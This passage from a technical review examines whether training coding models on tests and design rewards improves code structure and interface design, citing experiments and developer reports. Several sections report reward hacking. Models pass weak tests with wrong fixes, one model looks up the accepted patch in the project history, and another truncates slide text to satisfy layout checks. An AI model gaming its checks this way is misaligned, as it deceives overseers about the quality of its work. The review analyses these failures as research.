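| Gemma 4 26B, one attempt | 28.9 | 9.69 | 3.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B, best of four | 20.7 | 9.91 | 4.27 |
| Gemma 4 26B, GRPO and best of four | 14.0 | 9.37 | 4.44 |

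The issue count was about a third lower with GRPO than with best-of-four sampling alone, but the other measures hardly changed. The differences in complexity were within the margin of error. For the 31B model, the judge's score rose by 0.77 points, of which sampling accounts for 0.74. Human raters scored the GRPO models' code 0.07 points higher than best-of-four code on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

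Kadam concludes that training clearly beat best-of-n only on counts that the training analyzers helped to compute. A small exception is the judge's score for the 26B model, which rose by 0.17 points, more than the margin of error. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with a large improvement in how the models organise code.

In a sample of 440 programs, the issue count correlated at −0.81 with Kadam's own ratings of readability and maintainability, so programs with fewer issues were usually better. Using the count as a reward seems to have weakened that connection. The same thing happened without training when Kadam gave models their analyzer findings and let them revise their code. Issue counts fell to about half those of best-of-four sampling, yet the judge scored the revised code lower for all four models tested.

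These results do not contradict Robeyns and Aitchison's human comparison. Their models were about a tenth of the size and probably made more of the simple mistakes that analyzers catch. They also compared the model trained with the quality reward to a copy trained on tests alone, without sampling several attempts from that copy and selecting one. Doing so might have closed much of the gap between the two models too.

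In a broader comparison, Kadam ran 66 published techniques, including training methods, on Gemma 4 31B. Compared with a single attempt, 51 improved their target. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. All of this evidence concerns direct rewards and other deliberate attempts to improve code. Kadam did not train a model on tests alone, so the experiments do not measure how much such training improves structure.

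### Reward models that recognise readable code

An analyzer can find only faults that somebody has written a rule for. A reward model can learn from examples what developers regard as an improvement, so it might provide a better direct reward. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, one better than the other. Many pairs consisted of a file from a public project before and after a developer improved it. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability.

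Paul and colleagues then tested whether reward models could pick the better program from new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. The best scores among existing reward models were 89% on correctness but only 75% on readability. Some, including one built for code, did no better than chance on readability. A developer who used such a model as a reward might think they were encouraging good structure while mostly rewarding code that looked correct.

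They also trained versions of their eight-billion-parameter model on one kind of preference at a time. This is a small test of transfer, but it covers judging code rather than writing it.

| Preferences used in training | Accuracy on readability and maintainability |
|---|---|
| Memory use only | 56.3% |
| Security only | 58.8% |
| Speed only | 60.2% |
| Correctness only | 62.3% |
| Readability and maintainability only | 71.1% |
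| All five kinds | 86.1% |

Training on correctness left the model 12 points above chance at judging readability, while training on readability left it 21 points above. Training on speed did almost as well as training on correctness, although speed has no obvious connection with readability. Most of the 12 points therefore probably came from something general, such as learning how to compare two programs. Knowing which program is correct seems to add little to a model's judgement of which is easier to read.

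The 86.1% from training on everything is more encouraging because it suggests that learning one kind of preference helps a model learn the others, although that version also learned from far more pairs. Examples of good design may be most useful when a model also learns from other kinds of work, which is similar to Toner's guess about small, hand-picked datasets.

Themis shows that a better reward for readability is possible, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model trained on that reward. Paul and colleagues used their reward models to rank finished programs, not for reinforcement learning. Their largest model picked the correct program in about 82% of pairs altered to mislead a judge. A coding model in training would make many thousands of attempts and could learn to exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes. The readability examples also mostly show style changes within a single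 file, so a high score on them is not evidence that the reward model can judge architecture.

### Choosing training examples for their architecture

Whether a change fits an architecture depends on the project. A direct call from a clinic's booking code to its payment code might be normal in one project and break a basic rule in another. *Beyond Correctness* (Vasilevski, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two model judges. One estimates how much a task requires knowledge of the project's architecture. The other uses a rubric based on the project's source code to grade whether a patch (a proposed code change) follows the project's conventions.

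The researchers used these judges to help select 3,360 examples, then fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on them, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The tuned models solved up to 27.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check each solution. They solved up to 540% more tasks than the original models and up to 256% more than models tuned on unfiltered examples. The architectural quality of their patches also improved.

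Here, attention to architecture helped models pass tests, whereas Amodei expects learning to pass tests to improve design. The result still gives his claim some indirect support because it suggests that well-structured code is more likely to pass tests when a model works on a real project. But the models may have improved only because the selected tasks were better practice. They also learned by imitating examples, so nobody has shown that a reward for passing tests would have taught them the same habits.

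The improvement in patch quality is only as credible as the model judge that measured it. If that judge also selected the examples, the models may have learned its preferences along with good architecture. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) used both a model judge and automated checks to measure whether generated software obeyed stated architectural rules, such as a ban on direct calls between services. The two measures correlated at only 0.21. Each found violations that the other missed, so a reward based on either one would leave gaps for a model to exploit.

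### Tests that accept wrong fixes

The tests are also less reliable than the term "verifiable reward" suggests. Snowflake, a data company, examined 21,099 training tasks from three public collections while building Arctic-SWE, its system for training coding agents. Each task has a problem description, a set of tests and a patch known to solve the problem. In 17,861 tasks, the tests failed before the patch and passed after it, which is the usual quality check. Snowflake then had a model try to write a plausible but wrong fix for each of these. In 5,351 of them, or 30%, the wrong fix passed the tests.

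One task was to rename a component from EnumMeta to EnumType, because Python had made the same change. The tests check only whether a program can import something called EnumType. A single line that makes the new name refer to the old component passes all 20 tests without renaming anything. Most users would never notice. The fault is mainly in the code's structure, since later programmers will find two names for the same thing.

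The true share of weak tasks could be higher than 30%, because a stronger model might find wrong fixes that this one missed. It could also be lower if the projects' maintainers would have accepted some of the fixes the model labeled wrong.

Weak tests let careless fixes pass, which reduces the correlation between good structure and passing. If careless fixes are also easier to write, training may favour them, and the model could get better at passing tests while its designs get worse.

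Snowflake trained a model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. The model trained with stronger tests did better on separate software problems at every checkpoint, even though its training scores made it appear to learn less. By step 250, it solved 29.0% of its training tasks on every attempt, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the original tests. Snowflake attributes the difference to fixes that passed the original tests without repairing the fault.

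Models can also get the reward without writing a fix. Many training tasks include the project's full history, which contains the accepted patch. In one run, the model went from searching that history in about 5% of attempts to 99% within 200 steps. Snowflake now removes the history and blocks internet access.

A model trained only on tests has therefore often been rewarded both for solving the problem and for exploiting gaps in the tests. If an experiment with weak tests found no improvement in code structure, stricter tests might still produce one. But stricter tests can also make it harder to distinguish transfer from direct reward. A test that rejects the EnumType shortcut checks more of what was requested, and in doing so directly rewards a small piece of good structure.

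## Training experiments on interface design

Researchers who train models to design interfaces usually give a screenshot of the finished page to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. They use its score of the page as a direct reward for design.

### Rewarding appearance once a site works

In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with seven billion parameters, to build multi-page websites. One of their 101 test tasks was to build a clinical office's website with pages about the office and its services, a simple menu, a light cyan background and cadet blue components. The researchers supplied a template with the build settings and the system for moving between pages, and the model wrote the rest, so the experiment provides little evidence about architecture.

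A program first checks that the site has the required files, commands and format, then builds it and opens it in a browser. A site that fails the check or the build earns 0. Any other site earns:

reward = visual score + 0.1 × (no errors) + 0.1 × (reasoning format)

GPT-4o gives the visual score, from 0 to 5, based on screenshots. Its instructions cover correct display, relevance to the request, layout and beauty. The "no errors" term is 1 if the software's logs contain no errors, and the format term is 1 if the model wrote out its reasoning in the required place. Once a site builds, the visual score accounts for up to 5 of the 5.2 available points. The reward doesn't test whether a button works when clicked, because Jiang and colleagues considered such tests too slow and expensive to run during training.

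Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 600 websites written by GPT-4.1. The table shows the effect of each stage.

| Training | Sites that pass interactive checks | Sites that display without errors | Appearance (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 30.6% | 2.73 |
| Imitation only | 20.1% | 30.7% | 3.24 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 18.2% | 26.8% | 3.06 |
| Both | 29.2% | 95.9% | 3.94 |

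The appearance score evidently leaves out most sites that failed to display, because counting them as 0 would have limited the untrained model's average to about 1.5. So the rise to 3.94 does not come simply from more sites working. But GPT-4o provided both the reward and the final score, so the model may partly have learned to produce whatever GPT-4o scores highly.

Function improved less than appearance. Reinforcement learning after imitation tripled the share of sites that display without errors but raised the share that pass interactive checks by less than 50%, so many of the additional sites probably look right without doing what they should. The trained model passed 54.9% of the tests of design, such as whether a site uses the requested colours, compared with 62.7% for GPT-5. On tests of function, it passed 15.9%, compared with 36.9% for GPT-5. As the direct-reward explanation predicts,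 this small model came fairly close to GPT-5 on design, which the reward measured most directly.

To check the reward against human opinion, Jiang and colleagues asked three experienced front-end developers to rate 101 generated sites for function and visual appeal. The reward had a correlation of 0.762 with the combined ratings, so it accounts for about 58% of their variation. That is good agreement for such subjective ratings. But broken pages presumably got low scores from both the developers and the reward, which would raise the correlation even if the reward were poor at predicting which of two good pages the developers thought looked better.

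### What a reward for working code might do alone

Jiang and colleagues also trained versions with different weights on the "no errors" and format terms, setting each to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Weights of 0.1 gave the best overall results. Putting more weight on the "no errors" term generally made sites look worse and display less reliably, and often made them less functional. This may be because a page that does very little is the easiest to run without errors.

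These results don't show what a reward for working code achieves on its own, because every version kept the visual score. Such a reward could make designs plainer, because training can also shift unrewarded traits that correlate with the reward. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plain site builds successfully 95% of the time and gets a visual score of 2.5, while an elaborate one builds 80% of the time and gets 4. A reward of 1 for each successful build averages 0.95 for plain sites and 0.80 for elaborate ones, so training favours plain sites. If the reward is instead the visual score, with 0 for failed builds, the averages are about 2.4 and 3.2, and training favours elaborate sites.

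Rewarding a model for sites that build could still improve their appearance if careful planning helps with both. Jiang and colleagues could test this with one more run that gives every site that builds the same visual score. They already have most of what they need to calculate a transfer ratio, because the increase from 3.24 to 3.94 measures the effect of a mostly visual reward on a model that has finished imitation training. The extra run would measure how much of that increase a reward for working code can produce.

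### Looking at a page and clicking on it

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, included some testing of buttons in the reward. They combined the scores of three automated agents:

- The execution agent checks the page's basic syntax with fixed rules and gives 1 or −1. Its weight is 0.1.
- The static aesthetics agent uses GPT-5 to score a screenshot for how well it follows the request, how it looks and how clearly it is organised. Its weight is 0.8.
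- The interactive aesthetics agent uses GPT-4o to choose up to three important elements, try each one and compare the page before and after. It gives a point for each correct response, and its weight is 0.1.

In the first stage of training, two small models learned to imitate 358,000 examples, including charts and web pages. For each web page, two strong models each wrote a version, and GPT-5 picked the better-looking one. In the second stage, the small models were trained with GRPO on 20,000 new requests for web pages, and the three agents supplied the reward.

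The table gives results on 840 test requests. The screenshot score is out of 100, and the other score is the average number of interactions that worked per page.

| Stage | Screenshot, 4B model | Interactions, 4B model | Screenshot, 7B model | Interactions, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.3 | 0.67 | 46.3 | 0.38 |
| After imitation | 78.1 | 0.62 | 78.5 | 0.70 |
| After reinforcement learning with the three agents | 81.9 | 1.04 | 81.2 | 0.94 |

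Imitation produced 32 of the 35 points that the larger model gained on screenshots. Choosing good examples can therefore improve a model's designs a great deal before any reinforcement learning. Imitation and reinforcement learning contributed more equally to the smaller model's gain. Reinforcement learning also increased the number of working interactions by about two-thirds for the smaller model and a third for the larger.

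In their main ablation, Xiao and colleagues replaced the three agents with a model judge that read the page's code without seeing the page. The judge scored similar qualities to the static agent, but the gain over imitation almost disappeared. The smaller model reached 79.0 on screenshots. The larger one reached 78.2, slightly below its score after imitation. It is hard to tell from code alone whether two pieces of text will overlap on the screen. This version also dropped the syntax check and the clicking, so the comparison can't show how much the screenshot contributed by itself. It also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding working code, because the judge still scored design.

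GPT-5 selected the training examples, supplied most of the reward and scored the test pages, so human judgments are an important independent check. In blind comparisons on 100 requests, the trained model roughly tied with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. People preferred it to two open models of about 30 billion parameters slightly more than 55% of the time, but 100 pairs is a small sample for a margin of that size. People did not compare the trained model with its own earlier versions, so their votes don't directly confirm the gain from reinforcement learning.

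### Why rewarding similarity made pages worse

It seems easier to reward a model for copying a design than for inventing one, because a copy can be compared with the original. In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to turn a screenshot into code that reproduces it. The screenshot already settles the design, so the task tests how accurately the model carries out a design more than its taste. The choice of reward still made a large difference.

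Yang and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with several different rewards. One was the similarity between the target and the copy, measured with CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers that are similar for similar images. Training on this reward made drafts worse on both benchmarks than they had been after supervised fine-tuning. Training on a score from 0 to 100 by a vision-language model improved them moderately, and training on a ranking of several copies against one another worked best.

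CLIP captures the general appearance of a page but is much less sensitive to where things are. For example, GPT-5's pages scored almost 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's on element position, but less than 4 points higher on CLIP similarity. A copy of the clinic's calendar with the right colours but a misplaced cancel button could therefore score almost as well as an accurate one.

GRPO probably makes this problem worse. It divides by the group's standard deviation, so small differences become large advantages when all the scores are close together. If 16 copies have similarities between 0.79 and 0.81, the model learns as much from them as it would from similarities between 0.3 and 0.9, even if the smaller differences are mostly noise. Yang and colleagues found that absolute scores from a vision-language model are also noisy and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

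Their alternative, Relative Visual Policy Optimization, compares every pair of copies that display properly. Each of these copies gets 1 point, plus 1 for every copy it beats and 0.5 for every tie, while a copy that fails to display gets −1. Suppose the model makes four copies of the calendar page. The first beats the second and third, which tie with each other, and the fourth does not load. The rewards are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and −1. Judging more leniently or strictly doesn't change the rewards, as long as the judge still picks the better copy in each pair.

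The judge has to be good at comparing pages, however. The original vision-language model agreed with people on only 62 of 100 comparisons, and on 94 after Yang and colleagues trained it on 8,500 examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their description of the two judges suggests that the absolute scores came from the original model. If so, some of the advantage of ranking may come from the better judge rather than from ranking itself.

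The project also shows how several causes can contribute to one improvement. On Design2Code, a benchmark of real web pages, the share of copies that a model judge rated at least 80 out of 100 changed as follows:

| Stage | Share of good copies |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.0% |
| After further pretraining on web pages and their code | 53.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.6% |

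Direct reward produced about 9 of the 80 points gained. On a separate set of complex real pages, letting the model look at its result and revise it four times raised its score from 66% to 74% without further training. Someone who saw only the finished product could easily credit the reward with gains that came from pretraining or from the chance to revise.

Human raters confirmed at least part of the effect of reinforcement learning. On 69 tasks that asked for a change to an existing page, they rated the model 4.60 out of 5 after fine-tuning and 4.87 after reinforcement learning. The visual reward also did not make the model fix more elements at exact coordinates, which can make a page match a screenshot but would probably break the layout on a phone. The share of elements with fixed positions was 0.7% before reinforcement learning and 0.5% afterwards.

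### Designers' sketches and edits

Model judges are inexpensive, but their taste comes from another source. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) collected opinions directly from 21 designers at Apple. Each designer spent about ten minutes on each of four kinds of feedback: picking the better of two pages, writing comments, marking problems on a screenshot, and editing the page in design software. Most of the 1,460 resulting annotations were comparisons between two pages, because these take only seconds.

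Wu and colleagues turned every annotation into a pair of pages, an original and a revision, and labeled the revision as better. Designers made some of the revisions by editing the page directly. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page to follow the designer's advice. Six members of the research team then looked at a sample of pairs without knowing which page was labeled as better.

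| Feedback | Annotations | Researchers chose the same page | Result of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of all the models |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | No clear improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best of all the models |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to tune a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The same six researchers judged the designs in blind comparisons.

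Agreement on the rankings was no better than chance. Designers often disagree about such choices, and the researchers had removed the weakest pages, which left pairs with no obvious winner. A ranking also records only which of two flawed pages is better, whereas an edit shows how to repair a particular flaw. If the clinic's calendar hides the cancel button, one designer might make it darker and another might move it, and the model can learn something useful from both edits. Sketches probably did best in training because designers could produce nearly three times as many sketches as edits.

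So knowing that a developer rewarded design isn't enough to predict whether the model improved. Rewards based on more than a thousand professional judgements made a model slightly worse, while rewards based on 181 sketches improved it. But all the reward models also learned from pairs that an existing model of interface quality had labelled automatically, and tuning with that existing model alone produced some improvement.

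Wu and colleagues also used the sketch-based reward to tune Qwen3-Coder, a newer model with 30 billion parameters. In a second comparison, the judges preferred the tuned model's designs to those of GPT-5. This is impressive for so little designer time, but the judges were members of the research team and saw only a screenshot of each page's opening screen.

Even without tuning, Qwen3-Coder produced much better designs than Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model of about the same size, did after tuning with the sketch-based reward. Wu and colleagues point to general improvements in the newer generation, including about twice as much training data. This supports the pretraining explanation, though Qwen3-Coder's later training, on tests or on anything else, may also have contributed.

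### One person's taste as a reward

A small art project shows more clearly what a model learns from a visual reward. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes an open reproduction of a method by Surya Narreddi, who comes from art and design. An open model with 35 billion parameters writes short programs that paint a peach hibiscus. The reward is:

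reward = 0.05 × validity + 0.05 × length + 0.60 × wins + 0.30 × general appeal

The validity reward requires the program to run, paint something and not cheat, for example by writing text on the canvas. The length reward slightly favors longer programs. To calculate the wins, a vision-language model compares the painting with each of four references twice, once in each order. The references come from a set of 178 paintings that one person chose and sorted into "love" and "okay". HPSv3, a model trained on many people's choices between images, scores general appeal.

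Whose taste training rewards depends on the weights. Suppose one painting wins six of its eight comparisons and scores 0.5 for general appeal, while another wins two and scores 0.8. With full marks for validity and length, the first earns 0.70 and the second 0.49. If all the weight on wins moves to general appeal, the first earns 0.55 and the second 0.82, so training favours the second painting instead.

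The project tried three mixes, and the reward rose with each one. In the run without the hand-picked set, about three-quarters of the improvement came from bad paintings, such as nearly blank canvases, becoming rare, and the good paintings hardly improved. In the two runs that used the set, the good paintings also earned higher rewards, and the model covered about twice as much of the canvas with paint. Apparently, rewarding general appeal did little to improve a picture that already looked like a flower, and the hand-picked references gave the model a better target.

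The prompt also asked for 15 to 30 painted shapes, but the reward did not enforce this, and the model's paintings averaged between 7 and 9. Paintings within each run grew more alike as training continued, which is unsurprising with a single subject. A developer who rewarded booking pages for resembling a small set of favourites could similarly end up with a model that designs the same page for every clinic.

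The evidence that the paintings improved is fairly weak, since it consists mainly of the reward itself and the opinion of the person who chose the references. Other models generated all 178 references, so the reward trained the model toward one person's selection of model-made work rather than the style of any human painter.

### The step to released models

These experiments make direct reward a plausible cause of better interfaces in released models, partly because the training needs little computing power. Xiao and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage in about seven days on one machine with eight processors, and large AI companies can use far more. But the experiments show only that a reward can improve design, not that any company used such a reward or that it caused the improvement users noticed.

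Jiang and colleagues also began with a model that could hardly build a working site, so it had plenty of room to improve. A company training a model that already builds good sites might gain much less from the same reward. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same on screenshots as the models Xiao and colleagues trained, but those scores do not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic rewarded design, chose better examples or relied on pretraining.

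## What developers disclose about the rewards they use

Some companies have described the rewards they used to train models they released. None of the models below learned from checkable tasks alone. Kimi, the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, outlined its rewards when it announced the K2 model in 2025, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) covers those for K2's successor. Two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and DeepSeek, described their rewards in *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, described the rewards for its own coding model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

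| Model | Checkable work that earned rewards | Other qualities that earned rewards | Who or what scored those qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Mathematics, logic, programming | Quality of open-ended writing and answers | K2 itself, using rubrics |
| Kimi K2.5 | Reasoning and agent tasks | Helpfulness, level of detail, look of generated artifacts | Language models using several rubrics |
| GLM-5 | Mathematics, science, software repair, search | Writing, tone, layout and look of slides | Rules, reward models and language models |
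| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks with rules or test cases | "Hard-to-verify tasks", not named | The model itself, using rubrics |
| Composer 2 | Correct solutions to coding tasks | Brevity, coding style, software engineering principles | Not explained |

If one of these models designs better software than its predecessor, that alone is therefore not evidence of transfer from checkable tasks. But some of the disclosed rewards concern design more directly than others. K2.5, GLM-5 and Composer 2 were trained with rewards for appearance or code quality, whereas the rewards described for K2 concern writing and conversation.

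### From K2 to K2.5

On open-ended work, K2 ranks its own responses by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and others, written by Moonshot's data team, cover particular kinds of request. For software tasks, Moonshot collected code changes from GitHub and rewarded K2 when unit tests passed. If K2 organises code better than earlier models did, the improvement could be transfer from either the unit-test rewards or the rewards for good writing.

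Moonshot used model judges much more widely for K2.5. It used *generative reward models*, which are language models that write out an evaluation of a response, whereas an ordinary reward model only outputs a number. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, Moonshot added their scores to verified rewards for chat, search, coding agents and agents that generate artifacts. Among other qualities, the models scored the "aesthetic quality of generated artifacts". Moonshot does not list the kinds of artifact there, but web pages are an obvious candidate.

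So Moonshot rewarded K2.5 directly for appearance and scored its coding agents on more than whether their code passed. Moonshot's description of these reward models doesn't give their weight in the total reward or compare K2.5 with a version trained without them, so it doesn't show how much the reward for appearance mattered.

Much else changed between the two models. Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, with more weight on coding. It also fine-tuned K2.5 on responses written by K2, by a reasoning version of K2 and by specialised in-house models. If K2.5 designs a better calendar page for the clinic than K2, the cause could be the reward for appearance, the extra pretraining, the fine-tuning examples or its ability to see images. Improvements in the next model in the series are no easier to attribute to one cause. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports in its abstract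 that changes to the network and to the training and data recipes made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2.

### Cursor's rewards for coding style

Composer 2 is a better test case for code structure because Cursor trained it specifically to write software, in sessions that closely resemble those of its customers. But its reward also covered more than tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a reward for correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor does not explain in the report which principles it means or whether a program, a model or a person judges them.

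Cursor's engineers also watched the model during training and added rewards when they disliked what they saw. At one point the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. This is slight evidence against automatic transfer, since the code became harder to read while the model was being rewarded for solving coding tasks. Human taste can also enter training this way, because an engineer who penalizes an ugly habit is rewarding design directly.

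A small style reward can matter a lot once a model passes most of its tests. Suppose an attempt earns 1 for passing, plus up to 0.1 for style. If half the attempts pass, passing adds at least ten times as much reward as any difference in style. If all the attempts pass, their rewards differ only in style, so that is all training can reinforce. Direct rewards for quality therefore supply a growing share of the training signal as more tasks become easy for the model.

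GRPO's division by the standard deviation would exaggerate this effect. Suppose every attempt passes, the average reward is 1.05, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the tidiest program earns 1.09. That program's advantage is 0.04 before the division and 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2 after it. In a group where half the attempts pass and style earns nothing, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1, so GRPO would reinforce the tidiest program in the first group more strongly than the passing attempts in the second. Cursor dropped the division because it gave small differences in behaviour far too much weight when every attempt was equally correct.

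Cursor also reports an experiment that bears on pretraining and elicitation. It gave a smaller Qwen coding model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward afterwards. So a better base model can make later training more productive, which supports the pretraining explanation.

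Reinforcement learning raised both Composer 2's average result and its best result from several attempts on held-out tasks. Cursor takes this as a sign that training did more than make the model choose solutions it could already find. The result counts against a strict version of the elicitation explanation for coding, although a base model given many more attempts might still match it. Because Composer 2 was also rewarded for style, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tests.

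Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. If Cursor started from the finished model, Composer 2 also inherited the effects of Moonshot's reward for appearance, which someone studying only Cursor's training would miss.

### Rewards for slides and for working software

The most detailed of these accounts of a design reward concerns presentation slides. Z.ai's model writes its slides in HTML, the language of web pages, and *GLM-5* describes a reward with three levels:

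- Rules check the HTML for properties such as spacing, colour and typography, and detect invented or duplicate images.
- A renderer displays each slide and measures the size and position of its elements.
- Visual checks look for problems such as unusual patches of empty space.

Programs can calculate much of this, so Z.ai made slide design partly checkable, though it still rewards design directly. The same measurements would make sense for a booking page, which is also HTML, so training on slides might well improve the interfaces a model builds too.

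The model cut off text that did not fit and manipulated the spacing, which satisfied the measurements without making the slides better. Z.ai then changed the renderer to close these loopholes. The share of pages with the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%, but shape is very easy to measure and is weak evidence of taste.

People also compared GLM-5's slides with those of GLM-4.5, an earlier model. GLM-5 won 65% of comparisons on appearance, 57.5% on layout and 67.5% overall. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so Z.ai may have made as few as 40 comparisons. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for layout would run from about 42% to 73%, which includes 50%. The two models also differ in much more than the slide reward.

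For ordinary software work, GLM-5's training was closer to RLVR. Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments from real software projects in nine programming languages, with tests to check each solution. Some of the tasks were refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Tests can show that a refactored program still works, but usually not that it is better organised. The rewards in Z.ai's general training cover writing, translation, role-playing and similar tasks, but Z.ai does not list code structure among them.

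So an improvement in GLM-5's code structure would be a more plausible case of transfer than an improvement in its slides. But it would not be clear evidence of transfer, because Z.ai also greatly expanded the set of coding examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, including both frontend and backend code.

### Skills that pass between models

A design reward can also influence a model that is never trained with it directly. Z.ai trained a specialised slide model with the three-level reward, used the same scores to select that model's best slides, and added them to later training data. A model that imitates those slides learns indirectly from the reward, even though that stage of its training looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

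DeepSeek goes further by training separate specialists in different domains and then combining them. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each specialist went through fine-tuning and then GRPO with rewards for its domain. DeepSeek then trained one final model to match more than ten of them. In this method, *on-policy distillation*, the final model writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the specialists' probabilities for the same text:

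loss = sum over specialists of weight × KL(final model, specialist)

KL again measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and training minimizes the loss. This formula contains no verifier or design reward, but if one specialist learned good taste from a design reward, the final model can acquire it too. GLM-5's training also ended with on-policy distillation, mainly to recover skills that the later stages had weakened.

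Distillation makes a finished model harder to interpret, but the specialist models could provide unusually good evidence. If DeepSeek rewarded its coding specialist only for passing tests, comparing checkpoints from just before and just after that stage would be a clean test of whether the training also improved architecture and design. Outsiders would need both checkpoints and a full description of the reward.

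There is less evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Amodei did not connect the subjective rewards he mentioned with design, and OpenAI's brief account of Deep Research's training fitted two very different explanations. These companies have the same commercial reasons as Moonshot and Cursor to reward attractive pages and readable code, so they probably do. This is a guess based on incentives, and their documents discussed here do not confirm it.

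### How a rubric becomes a reward

Moonshot and DeepSeek both guide their model judges with rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows how a language model can write one. The model receives a question and a reference answer, and it produces a list of criteria, each with a title, a description and a weight. The criteria fall into four categories:

- *Essential* criteria cover critical facts or safety checks, and a response that misses one is invalid.
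- *Important* criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- *Optional* criteria cover style or extra depth.
- *Pitfall* criteria cover common mistakes and omissions.

A judge marks the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks. One simple formula is a weighted average. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) uses one to score answers from models that search for information. An answer earns 1 point for a criterion it supports, 0.5 for one it partly supports and 0 for one it does not support:

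reward = sum of (weight × points) ÷ sum of weights

The following table applies this formula to two versions of the clinic's booking system, with made-up criteria and weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: the cancellation rule is in one place | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Important: the booking code does not depend on the payment code | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Optional: names are descriptive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
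| Pitfall: the design avoids layers that nothing uses | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Version B fails an Essential criterion, which should make it invalid, but it still scores 0.55. A simple average can therefore teach a model to satisfy minor criteria while ignoring a major one. A developer could prevent this by giving 0 to any response that fails an Essential criterion.

A rubric makes a judgement easier to inspect because the developer can see which criterion lowered the score. But a person or model still has to decide what good design is, for example, whether unused layers matter twice as much as descriptive names.

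The evidence from *Rubrics as Rewards* is also less relevant to design than the idea suggests, because the prompt that generates its rubrics relies on a reference answer, which a new interface does not have. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) notes that the method was not evaluated in settings without verifiable rewards, such as long research reports. The method may still work in those settings, but its success on questions with reference answers is weak evidence that it would work on software architecture.

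Rubrics may be most useful when combined with verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The mixture worked better than either reward alone. Yin and colleagues found that adding mathematics practice brought no such benefit for chat, so whether mixing helps probably depends on the tasks. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct mathematical answer. A software rubric could similarly penalise a tangled program that passes its tests.

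### How accurate the judges are

A rubric reward is only as accurate as the judge's marks. The search study trained a small, four-billion-parameter model as a *generative verifier*, a language model that checks a response by writing a verdict. It tested the verifier on criteria for long research reports. The score below is F1, which combines the share of a judge's verdicts that are right with the share of correct verdicts it finds, and runs from 0 to 1.

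| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Small model before training as a verifier | 0.59 |
| Small model after training as a verifier | 0.63 |
| Much larger model, with 235 billion parameters | 0.69 |

*An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* describes the small model's gain as substantial, but training closed only 4 of the 10 points between it and the larger model, which was itself far from perfect. These judges only had to decide whether an answer supported a stated point. Judging whether an architecture is easy to extend is probably harder and would probably lead to more mistakes.

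Random mistakes in a reward mostly slow training down, because they partly cancel out over many attempts. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them. *GLM-5* makes a similar distinction, describing reward models that output a score as consistent but easy to hack, and generative reward models as more robust but less consistent. Z.ai therefore combined both with fixed rules.

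### How models game their judges

Generative judges are less safe than that description might suggest. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges by using them to train other models. The experiment used one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of truth, and smaller judges were trained on its choices between pairs of responses. Some reasoned before giving a verdict and others did not. Each kind of judge then supplied the reward for training a model.

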